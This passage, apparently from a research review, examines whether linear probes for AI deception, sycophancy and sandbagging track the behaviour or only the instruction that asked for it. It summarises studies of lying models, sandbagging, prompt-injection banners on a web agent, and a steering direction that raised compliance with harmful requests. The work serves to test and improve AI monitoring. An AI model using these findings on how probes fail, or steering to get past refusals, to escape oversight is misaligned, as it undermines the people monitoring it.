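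Refusals are another check, because the model doesn't carry out the instruction. Qwen complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts from the benchmark WildJailbreak and 9 of 300 from DeceptionBench. PRISM still recovered 62% of the adversarial instructions from WildJailbreak and 87% from DeceptionBench. In one example from the main test set, Qwen refused a role-play request that came with a detailed brief for a software developer. PRISM listed the seven parts of the brief, while the earlier methods described the refusal.

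However, refusals often mention what was requested, so a reader might infer the request from the text alone, and the results on these two benchmarks include no text-only reader for comparison. The developer's brief is harder to explain this way, but it is a single example chosen as an illustration. If the finding holds up, the activations from a blunt answer would still encode an earlier request for flattery.

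### Which response tokens contain the instruction?

PRISM takes its 128 vectors as separate inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the instruction remains in their average. Averaging should preserve any effect the instruction has on every token. Jayabahu's control with inserted responses is more direct evidence for this, because its probes used averaged activations.

The instruction can be recovered from all parts of a response. PRISM's coverage was 0.794 on the first 128 tokens and between 0.664 and 0.710 on later 128-token stretches, up to token 1,023. Only the longer responses reach the later stretches, so the prompts differ too. Coverage depends more on the layer than on the position in the response. Gressel and colleagues trained simpler versions of PRISM on nine layers, and average coverage rose from 0.133 at layer 2 to 0.654 at layer 16, then fell to 0.487 at layer 31.

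These figures reflect both the response's wording and the information attention carries over from the prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, isolated the contribution of attention by putting two different prompts before the same human-written passage. The passage was unrelated to either prompt, so its wording couldn't reveal which one preceded it. The prompts were short texts that differed by one word, were paraphrases or translations of each other, or were unrelated.

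The difference between the activations shrank with the distance $t$ from the prompt, roughly as

$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}.$$

Beyond the first layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At 0.6, each doubling of the distance reduces the difference by about a third. The variation in activations between passages stayed about the same, so the prompt also becomes harder to detect as the text goes on.

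The prompt's effect on a response mean therefore depends on the response's length. Suppose the formula holds from the first token with $\alpha = 0.6$, and the difference points in the same direction at every token. The first ten tokens of a 100-token response then contribute about a third of the prompt's total effect on the mean, and the effect on the mean of a 400-token response is a little under half as large as for a 100-token one. If flattering answers are shorter than plain ones, the prompt will affect their means more, even if the two prompts have equally large effects at each token position.

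Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, while a real response keeps using words that its instruction called for. That may be why PRISM's coverage falls so slowly over a response. Xiang's prompts were also ordinary text rather than instructions to behave a certain way, so an instruction the model has to keep following may fade at a different rate.

Xiang warns that attention weights are a misleading guide to which tokens contain the most of the instruction, because the very first token gets a high share of attention even though it means little. *SinkTrack* (2026) notes that this token keeps its high share as a model generates text, while attention to the other initial tokens, which hold the instructions, drops sharply. A token's attention to the prompt also doesn't reflect information that reaches it indirectly, through earlier response tokens.

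Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, nevertheless got good results by choosing tokens in this way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for its thoughts on general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it." Half of the prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. The researchers then built steering vectors from a single token in each layer, choosing the one with the greatest attention to the instruction:

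$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p} \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} a^{\ell}_{tj}(p).$$

Here $a^{\ell}_{tj}(p)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ when the prompt is $p$.

The candidates were the four tokens that the chat template puts at the end of every prompt: a marker that opens the speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. These tokens are adjacent and never change, yet they gave very different vectors. For fears, vectors from the opening marker steered the model successfully in 74.5% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker had the higher success rate, 99.0% compared with 72.5% for the opening marker. Using attention to choose a token at each layer gave an average success rate of 78.2% over five kinds of concept, compared with 61.3% for the best fixed token.

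Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the instruction, but this worked less well. They suggest that the change includes effects unrelated to the concept, such as the shift in every later token's position. An instruction's effect also depends on the question. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should matter a lot when the user asks about the model's greatest fear, but hardly at all when the user asks about the colour of the sky.

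All four tokens come before the response, so this is only indirect evidence about the response. But if neighbouring template tokens can differ this much, response tokens probably do too. The choice of tokens made little difference to the probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, but most of the options there averaged over several tokens, which would smooth out such differences, and the test measured detection rather than steering.

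Davarmanesh and colleagues want the instruction's effect to be strong, because they use it to make the vector. Someone trying to avoid that effect could instead keep only response tokens that attend weakly to the instruction. Xiang's warning applies here, because those tokens may still pick up information about the instruction from other response tokens.

### Filtering tokens and removing the instruction

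Another approach is to discard the tokens that reveal the behaviour. This is standard practice when testing monitors that read a model's output, since a monitor that relies on statements like "I will answer this wrongly on purpose" won't catch a model that doesn't write them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) applies this approach to probes in sandbagging, sycophancy and bias settings. Filtering out the revealing text, which included system prompts and the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

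Probes for malicious intent can depend on wording even more heavily. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. Probes with no information left would have scored about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means they ranked more than nine in ten pairs of malicious and benign examples the wrong way round, so something in the remaining text was still influencing them.

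Filtering out a token removes it completely from a text monitor's input, but a probe's input may still contain information from that token in the activations at the remaining ones. Suppose a model instructed to flatter writes, "The user wants praise, so I'll be generous. Your poem is a triumph." Filtering out the first sentence before averaging the activations changes only which vectors enter the average, as leaving out the prompt's tokens does. The vector at "triumph" can still reflect both the instruction and the first sentence.

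To remove the instruction from the context, the researcher has to record activations on the response again under the default prompt. The sentence about praise is still in the response, so the token "triumph" can attend to it. The researcher can also delete that sentence before the second pass, but the text is then no longer exactly what the model wrote.

In Gressel and colleagues' work, PRISM recovers 77% of the instructions even though its input never includes the prompt's tokens. Blocking attention to the prompt lowers that to 54%.

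A fall in AUROC after filtering is therefore hard to interpret. It may understate how much a probe depends on the revealing text, since the remaining activations can still contain information from that text. It may also overstate this dependence, since a model may represent flattery most strongly in the sentence where it decides to flatter, and filtering out that sentence would also discard evidence of the behaviour.

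*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* avoids part of this problem by training models to show the behaviour without putting it into words, so no statement of it in the output can affect the activations at later tokens. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The bias probe kept about a third of its advantage over guessing, and the sandbagging probe almost none. The extra training might also have changed how the models represent the behaviour, which would lower the scores even for a probe that didn't depend on the text.

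## How can one tell whether a direction follows the behaviour or the instruction?

Filtering a response's text doesn't change the labels, which may not distinguish the behaviour from the instruction. Suppose a model lies whenever the prompt asks it to and never otherwise. The labels "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" then apply to exactly the same examples. The same is true after a judge removes the disobedient answers. A probe trained on one label is therefore the same as a probe trained on the other, with the same accuracy and AUROC, however many examples there are.

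### How often do the two labels agree?

Most models disobey sometimes, so the overlap is a matter of degree. Jayabahu gives a formula for it. Each question appears once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one, and the labels agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. Under the honest instruction, the labels agree when the model tells the truth. Under the deceptive one, they agree when it lies. The formula assumes that every answer is either true or false, and that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie on every question counted.

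If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% under the deceptive one, the rate is ½(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.925. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore be right about lying 92.5% of the time. With 100 answers under each instruction, the counts are:

| | The model told the truth | The model lied |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest instruction** | 95 | 5 |
| **Deceptive instruction** | 10 | 90 |

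Only the 15 answers on which the labels disagree can distinguish the two explanations. A perfect lie detector would get them all right and an instruction probe none. Across all the answers, however, the instruction probe would have an AUROC of 0.93 and look like a good lie detector that makes a few mistakes.

A regression that includes both labels can estimate their separate effects from these 200 answers, but not very precisely. Because the labels have a correlation of 0.85, the regression needs about 3.6 times as many examples for the same precision as it would if they were uncorrelated.

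Jayabahu measured the agreement rate in the secret-bit game, counting only trials with a rival. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B obeyed the standard instructions every time, so their rate was 1.000. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, for a rate of 0.785. When only a hint replaced the deceptive instruction, Gemma lied on 3.8% of trials and its rate fell to 0.519.

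A low rate isn't always useful. If a model never lies, the rate is exactly 0.5, but there are no lies to test the probe on. Instruction-pair probes like those in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* have a similar problem with fixed text, because the instruction doesn't change whether a statement is true.

A researcher can also use the agreement rate to estimate how much data a test needs. Suppose they want at least 25 truthful answers under the deceptive instruction. If the model obeys 90% of the time, that takes about 250 answers under the instruction, and if it obeys 99% of the time, about 2,500. These are averages, so a given run could fall short. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B lied on all 1,490 trials with a deceptive instruction, so there were no disobedient answers under that instruction. The overall agreement rate was 0.985 rather than 1 because the model sometimes lied under the honest instruction.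 The researcher therefore needs the agreement rate for the specific group they plan to split.

### How the overlap can mislead

Jayabahu's main experiments concern the same overlap in probes meant to detect the truth. In the game, the model should tell an ally the secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer are always the same on ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials could follow either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true bit has an AUROC of exactly 0.9 for the required answer.

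Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable. The first probe's AUROC was low because it ranked the trials by something close to the required answer, not because the model had hidden or lost the truth.

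Jayabahu's main recommendation, based on this comparison, is to train truth probes on honest and deceptive cases together whenever labelled deceptive cases are available. Jayabahu also recommends separating the meaning of an answer from the symbol that expresses it. In these experiments, the model answered with one of two letters, and the letter for each value changed from trial to trial, so a probe that detected only the upcoming letter would fail.

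The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, compared with 350 for the other, so the larger training set may explain some of the improvement. The system prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe might have recovered a copy of it. To address this, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the bit was unreadable through layer 16 and perfectly readable by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That is evidence against simple copying, although the model didn't deceive reliably in this version.

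An overall lying rate can also be misleading. After training, a Llama and a Mistral model each gave rivals the same answer every time. That answer was false on 46.5% and 53.5% of trials respectively, which could be mistaken for partial success at deception. Likewise, a model that praises every poem would seem to flatter half its users if half the poems were bad. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the lying rate separately for each true answer.

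Comparing probe scores across prompts can also be misleading if researchers retrain the probe for each prompt. Jayabahu compared 14 wordings of the rule about rivals on instructed Llama-3.1-8B. Retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained on a reference wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Much of the apparent difference between prompts came from retraining the probe.

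A fixed probe is not always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the stated-bit game to the version with the comparison, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a retrained probe reached 1.000. The recommendation is to report results from both fixed and retrained probes.

### Splitting the cases by what the model did

If a model sometimes disobeys the instruction, researchers can score its obedient and disobedient answers separately. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 models that answered factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The probes used the activation at the last token of each response, after the model had given its answer. Depending on the model's size, 29% to 41% of responses under the deceptive prompt still contained the correct answer.

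A lie detector should do badly on those questions, because the model gave the correct answer under both prompts. The probes did equally well on both groups:

| Model | AUROC where the model lied | AUROC where it gave the correct answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt condition rather than successful deception.

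The check for lying was crude, since it only searched the response for the correct answer as a string of text. It counted an answer that mentioned "World War II" as a lie because the expected string was "WWII". It could also make the opposite mistake, for example by passing an answer that named the right song only to deny that it was right. But such errors are unlikely to explain the result. If a share $f$ of the supposedly correct answers were really lies, a perfect lie detector that gave all truthful answers the same score would have an AUROC of

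$$0.5 + \frac{f}{2}$$

on that group. To reach 0.998, more than 99% of those answers would have to be lies.

The split leaves open whether the probe detects the instruction or an intention to deceive. A model might try to lie and still give the correct answer, for instance because it is wrong about the facts. Kumar thinks the identical scores favour the simpler explanation, that the probe recognises the type of prompt, but does not rule out intention. Deciding between the two explanations would require deceptive answers that no system prompt had asked for.

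A stricter version compares lies with truthful answers under the same deceptive instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction should have an AUROC of about 0.5 here, even if its overall AUROC is high. Jayabahu ran this test on Gemma-2-9B with five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, using games and wordings in the test set that were not in the training set. The model obeyed in 238 test cases and disobeyed in 52. The probe's AUROC for lying was 0.705 at layer 8, 0.593 at layer 32 and 0.365 at the final layer.

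The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. Jayabahu held out one pair of instructions at a time, but only two pairs had at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient cases. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one pair and 0.080 for the other. The probe tended to score lies higher than truthful answers for the first pair but strongly tended to score them lower for the second, so its scores had no consistent relationship with lying. A less careful split, in which test cases could come from the same games as training cases, gave AUROCs of 0.721 to 0.840 and would have hidden this inconsistency.

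These activations came from the end of the prompt and depended only on the prompt, so the obedient and disobedient cases necessarily had different prompts. Comparing response-token activations across several answers to the same prompt, as researchers do with default answers, would be cleaner. If every prompt included the flattery instruction, neither the instruction nor the poem could explain a difference in activations between flattering and blunt answers to the same prompt.

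### Replacing the instruction with a meaningless one

Sometimes a probe responds merely to the presence of extra text. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text, and placed a banner with a malicious instruction over the screenshot at one step of each task. The replays used the recorded actions, so the model's own choices couldn't affect later steps. They then trained a probe to distinguish the steps with banners from the clean ones, and it had an AUROC of 0.998 on 20 held-out tasks.

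They then replaced the malicious banner with three others in the same place, with the same shape and colours. One contained gibberish with the same number of characters, one contained a harmless instruction, and one was a coloured rectangle without text. The probe stayed the same throughout.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
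| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) |

The probe distinguished gibberish from clean steps as well as it distinguished the real attack from clean steps, but it couldn't reliably tell gibberish from the attack. Its near-perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model recognised a malicious instruction. Li and colleagues would accept that the probe separates clean steps from this kind of attack on this data, but not that it detects malicious content.

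The last column compares the two banners directly, because the attack could score even higher than the gibberish when each is compared with clean steps. The interval, 0.327 to 0.647, is wide enough that a difference could still exist. The gibberish also kept some of the attack's punctuation and capital letters, so the probe might have responded to the look of an attack rather than to text in general.

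The malicious banner scored higher than the harmless banners in 18 of the 20 tasks, which suggests that content may have some effect. But the team had only five harmless messages. The abstract of *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, which appears to describe the same study, states that the controls "do not prove content blindness".

Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the web page's underlying text and in the output of the agent's tools. Probes for these attacks had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. This was inevitable, since every attack added text and every clean prompt had a length difference of zero, but it does show that the two groups could be told apart without understanding the instruction. When the team instead inserted harmless text of roughly the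 same length, the probes scored it higher than the attack in 70% and 85% of the tasks.

The same test would work for the flattery direction. The researcher could replay one plain answer about the poem after the flattery instruction, after gibberish of the same length, and after an unrelated instruction, such as one to mention the weather, so that only the prompt varies. If all three raise the flattery score equally, the direction responds to having something extra in the prompt. If only the flattery instruction raises it, the direction is sensitive to the request for flattery. That would still not show that it tracks flattery itself, because the answer in the test isn't flattering.

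### Predicting single cases

A direction may detect situations where a behaviour is likely without tracking the behaviour itself. An informal experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested this for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might sandbag if it recognises that it is being tested, so a direction for "this is a test" could be a way to catch sandbagging.

Such a direction is hard to find because test questions often have a recognisable format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for test settings largely tracked the structure of benchmark questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a paired training design recovers a genuine signal by breaking the link between format and setting. The experimenter followed this approach, presenting each question as a test and as ordinary use, in both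 a benchmark format and a natural one. Within each pair, only a short phrase indicated whether the question was a test.

The difference of means had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases, and about 0.81 with new phrases and matched formats. Controls such as random directions and prompt length reached about 0.64. Layer 24 produced the 0.99 with familiar phrases, but with new phrases it reached only 0.635, compared with 0.910 for layer 8. Choosing the layer by its score on familiar phrases would therefore have favoured one where the direction mostly followed the phrases.

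The experimenter then looked at individual multiple-choice questions. Of 300 questions, the model answered 153 correctly when prompted to be honest. When prompted to sandbag, it got 100 of those 153 wrong. The direction's score did not predict which ones it got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.542 at layer 24, with a standard error of about 0.05, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 across the layers tested.

Steering with the direction at layer 12 didn't clearly change how often the model sandbagged. Accuracy differed by 1.8 percentage points between the strongest positive and negative steering, no more than random directions could produce. But the steering was very weak, and stronger steering might have had an effect.

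The labels for individual questions were also doubtful. The experimenter tried to identify sandbagging a second way, by adding small random changes to the model's weights and checking whether its accuracy recovered. The two methods agreed on only 82 of the 153 questions (54%), so a detector that worked well on one set of labels could score near chance on the other. The model may also have recognised the test on every question and got only some answers wrong because the questions varied in difficulty. The experiment supports calling this a direction for test framing but gives no evidence that it tracks sandbagging.

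### Choosing a set of controls

Answers that disobey the instruction are the most direct test, but some models produce very few. Weakening the instruction produces more of them, as Gemma's response to the hint shows, but it also changes the prompt. Jayabahu tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the behaviour by rewording an instruction that had made Llama lie to 80.5% of rivals. The similar wordings produced lies in only 56% to 59% of cases, so the behaviour had changed along with the text. Sampling repeatedly under one instruction avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same.

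One can also test the direction on answers that show the behaviour without an instruction, which are in the opposite cell of the table of counts. These answers need the same labelling rule as the instructed ones. Luikham, for instance, labelled instructed answers by their system prompt and spontaneous ones with a judge model, so part of any difference in probe scores could come from the labels. Using the same judge for both sets would prevent that.

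Testing a probe on wordings held out of its training shows whether it has merely learned particular phrases. Jayabahu trained probes to recognise the deceptive instruction in four pairs of wordings and tested them on the fifth. At layers 24 and 32, the AUROC was at least 0.974 whichever pair was held out. At layer 8, it fell to 0.404 for the one pair that avoided contrasts such as "truth" and "falsehood". The early-layer probes seem to have relied on such words, while the later-layer ones generalised across wordings. But every label in this test came from the instruction, so even a perfect score would not show that the probe detects lying.

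A classifier given only the response text provides a baseline for how much can be detected from wording alone. If it does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing to detection on that data. The probe could still be tracking the behaviour, since flattery is largely a matter of wording. If the probe does better, the extra information might come from the prompt or from something the model computes but does not express. Replaying the response under the default prompt helps to distinguish these two sources, but it may also remove an intention that the instruction created.

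It helps to decide in advance what would count as failing each control. Li and colleagues fixed their main probe test beforehand but added the gibberish banner after seeing the 0.998 figure, so they treat the results as exploratory. The table shows what each result would support.

| Control and what counts as passing | What a pass supports | What a failure supports | What a failure does not show |
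|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that disobey the instruction get low scores | The direction does more than detect the instruction | The direction detects the instruction or an intention to follow it | Which of the two it detects |
| The behaviour gets high scores without the instruction | The direction works on the uninstructed cases tested | The direction relies on something specific to instructed cases | That the model has no direction for uninstructed behaviour |
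| Scores separate obedient from disobedient answers to the same prompt | The direction tracks the behaviour or a style that goes with it | The direction has no measurable link to individual cases | That there is no link, if the labels are noisy or disobedient answers are few |
| The real instruction scores higher than gibberish or an unrelated instruction | The direction is sensitive to what the instruction asks for | Extra text, or having any instruction, could explain the score | That the meaning of the instruction has no effect |
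| The probe works on held-out wordings | The probe does not depend on the phrases it was trained on | The probe learned particular words | That a probe trained on more varied wordings would also fail |
| The probe does better than a classifier that sees only the response | The activations add information that the classifier missed | The wording is enough to explain the score | That the probe detects style rather than the behaviour |

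## Does instructed behaviour use the same internal directions as unprompted behaviour?

Even if the controls show that a direction tracks flattery and not the request for it, it could still be the wrong direction for a model that flatters unasked, because the model might produce the two kinds of flattery in different ways. If the model uses one mechanism for both, researchers can study instructed flattery, which is easy to collect, and apply the results to the uninstructed kind. Otherwise, removing every trace of the prompt would not make the direction the right one for uninstructed flattery.

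Two studies, one on values and one on deception, compared the internal directions for instructed and unprompted behaviour. A third study compared instructions to be truthful or deceptive with a neutral prompt.

### What a partial overlap can mean

The usual starting point is the cosine similarity between a direction from instructed answers and one from default answers. Suppose flattery contributes the same vector $b$ to both. The instructed direction also contains a leftover $m$ from the instruction, and the default direction contains a leftover $q$ from the questions that tend to bring out flattery. If these three vectors are at right angles to one another, then

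$$\cos = \frac{|b|^2}{\sqrt{|b|^2+|m|^2}\;\sqrt{|b|^2+|q|^2}}.$$

If all three have the same length, the cosine is 0.5. A value well below 1 is therefore compatible with a single mechanism.

Two separate mechanisms can give the same cosine. Suppose instructed and uninstructed flattery contribute vectors at right angles to each other, but both kinds of answer are full of exclamation marks. If that shared style has as large an effect as each mechanism, the cosine is again 0.5.

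Sampling error also lowers the cosine. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the cosines between each estimated direction and the one that unlimited data would give. If the errors are independent, the observed cosine will be about $r_1 r_2$ times the true one. If both are 0.8, two identical directions would have an observed cosine of about 0.64. Researchers can estimate this limit by computing the same direction from each half of the data and comparing the two results.

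A cosine similarity above chance is weak evidence by itself that instructed and unprompted behaviour use the same direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so any shared feature of the data will raise the similarity above chance.

### Values with and without a prompt

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied ten human values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including achievement, benevolence and power. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other open models 26,334 opening messages from real conversations, once with an empty system prompt and once with an instruction in the system prompt to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers in each run by whether they expressed the value. The intrinsic vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups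 of answers in the first run, and the prompted vector is the same difference in the second run.

Both groups in the prompted run have a value prompt in the context, unlike in the usual instructed recipe, so the effect of the prompt's text should largely cancel. But only the answers that express the value obey the prompt, so the prompted vector may combine the value with obedience. The intrinsic vector can't include obedience to the prompt, because the first run had no such instruction.

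The two vectors for each value had a positive cosine similarity at every layer. When Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, the prompted vectors lost 32% to 73% of their norm. This implies cosine similarities between about 0.73 and 0.96 if "norm" means ordinary length, or between about 0.57 and 0.85 if it means squared length, so the overlap is large in either case.

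Some of the similarity between the two vectors probably comes from the messages. Both runs used the same messages, but within each run, the answers that express the value responded to different messages from the answers that don't. In the paper's example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value goes to someone who wants a higher salary, and the answer that doesn't goes to someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by productivity. Both vectors could therefore contain a difference between career questions and other questions, even if the model expressed the value in unrelated ways with and without the instruction.

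To show that the shared part represents values, Han and colleagues compared it with Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fit for four broad groups of values was 0.71 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.56 for random directions. The 95% intervals overlap slightly on this model and widely on the other two. The topics of the messages might also form such a circle, since questions about helping friends resemble questions about helping society more than questions about beating rivals.

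The team next tested whether each vector still had an effect without the part it shared with the other. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the full vectors and with the remainders. The table shows the average change in the model's scores on a standard values questionnaire across five languages.

| Vector added | Multiple-choice answers (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
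| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the part along the prompted vector | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the part along the intrinsic vector | +1.62 | +0.52 |

In multiple choice, the prompted remainder kept 73% of the full vector's effect and the intrinsic remainder kept 27%, but in free-form answers both kept about half. The free-form result weakens what would otherwise look like good evidence that prompting adds a mechanism of its own. If the prompted remainder were a second, stronger mechanism for holding a value, its advantage should not depend so much on the answer format.

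Much of what prompting adds is also common to all the values. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476. They also compared the vectors for power with the altruism direction from *Persona Vectors*, which also comes from prompted answers. The cosine similarity was 0.03 for the intrinsic vector and 0.23 for the prompted one. Power is not an altruistic value, so the increase probably reflects something prompted answers share.

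Han and colleagues suggest that this common direction represents compliance with system prompts, which would fit how they formed the groups. They tested it on harmful requests, giving Llama-3.1-8B each request under nine system prompts that encouraged it to comply. Without steering, at least one of the nine attempts succeeded for 13% of requests in the AdvBench benchmark. Adding the common direction raised this to about 96%.

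A direction for obeying instructions should also help with harmless ones. But on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as including a keyword or using a certain format, the same steering cut Llama's accuracy from 30% to 15% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's only from 28.5% to 30.4%. Han and colleagues conclude that the direction can't add skills the model lacks. That would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why Llama's fell by half. The steering may have damaged the model, or the direction may represent something narrower than compliance, such as a reduced tendency to refuse.

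### Is the difference only in the wording?

Steering with the prompted vectors also produces a narrower vocabulary than steering with the intrinsic ones. For achievement, the most frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic one. This could be because the value prompts name and define the value.

Han and colleagues checked this with prompts that described the behaviour without naming the value. For achievement, they told the model that it tended to seek out difficult tasks and set itself demanding goals. On a length-adjusted measure of how varied the word pairs were, the original prompts scored 0.322, the new ones 0.400 and the intrinsic vectors 0.422. The new prompts therefore closed 78% of the gap between the original prompts and the intrinsic vectors, which looks larger than the "slight" recovery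 in diversity that Han and colleagues report.

The result was different when the team converted the vectors directly into scores for the next token. They measured how widely each vector spread probability over the vocabulary, and the average was 0.141 for the original prompts, 0.159 for the new ones and 0.313 for the intrinsic vectors. The new prompts therefore closed only about 10% of the gap between the original prompts and the intrinsic vectors. So the name of the value seems to explain most of the narrowness in the steered text but little of it in the vectors. The vector result is the better evidence for a real difference, although the new prompts can still call for a narrow set of words without containing those words.

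Leftover context should also be strongest near the start of a response, because a prompt's influence fades with distance. Han and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from the first five, middle five or last five response tokens and compared them with vectors averaged over all tokens. The figures are changes in the questionnaire score.

| Model and vector | All tokens | First five | Middle five | Last five |
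|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intrinsic | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

On Qwen, the first five tokens kept 86% of the intrinsic effect and 81% of the prompted one. The value prompt can't be the reason early tokens work well on Qwen, because the intrinsic vector is computed without one. The user's message could be the reason, since it also comes just before the response. On Llama, the first five tokens kept a third of the prompted effect and none of the intrinsic one, which is what we would expect from leftover context.

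Han and colleagues conclude that information about the value is spread over the whole response. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token position, because an average over all tokens is also less noisy than an average over five. Averaging five tokens drawn at random from the whole response would be a fairer comparison.

The team also looked for neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward networks, that push activations along the component the two vectors share or along the components specific to each. On Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the shared neurons raised the questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those specific to the intrinsic one. This favours a common mechanism, but there were more shared neurons, so amplifying them was a bigger intervention. The team also used the two vectors to choose the neurons,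 so any effect of the messages on the vectors would also affect which neurons were chosen.

### Lies that nobody asked for

To study deception, Luikham used scenarios in which the system prompt states a fact and the user then asks about it. In one instructed scenario, a delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish its route, and the prompt instructs Llama-3.1-70B to answer honestly, fabricate, or omit relevant facts. In one uninstructed scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failed and a worker was hurt. Reporting the incident would lead to a stop-work order and heavy fines.

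The second prompt includes an incentive, so it isn't a neutral default prompt. The honest answers also come from scenarios with incentives, so the comparison controls for the presence of an incentive but not for differences between the scenarios.

Luikham trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on the other. The table gives results at layer 35 of 80, where the probes did best.

| Training activations | Test activations | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
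|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed, response | Uninstructed, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Uninstructed, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on uninstructed lies did even better on instructed ones, while probes trained on instructed lies transferred less well to uninstructed ones. Luikham suggests that uninstructed lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also detects the more obvious traces of instructed lies. Another possible explanation is that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on features specific to one setting.

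This asymmetry would also appear if instructed and unprompted behaviour shared one mechanism and the instruction was left in the context, because only the probe trained on instructed answers could have learned to rely on the instruction. If the two behaviours used separate mechanisms, transfer should have been poor in both directions.

The score of 0.893 is striking because the probe was trained on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. It could learn only from the instruction and the model's preparation to follow it, yet it detected lies in conversations with no such instruction. However, this was the best result for instructed probes among the combinations of token positions that Luikham tried. At layers 20 and 25, the same kind of probe scored at chance (0.500).

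The similarity might also come from the text of the answers. In both settings, a lie conflicts with a fact in the system prompt, so a probe could detect that conflict without detecting any mechanism for lying. Running the same conversations through a different model would test this. If probes on the second model's activations transferred equally well, the similarity would more likely come from reading a false answer than from producing one.

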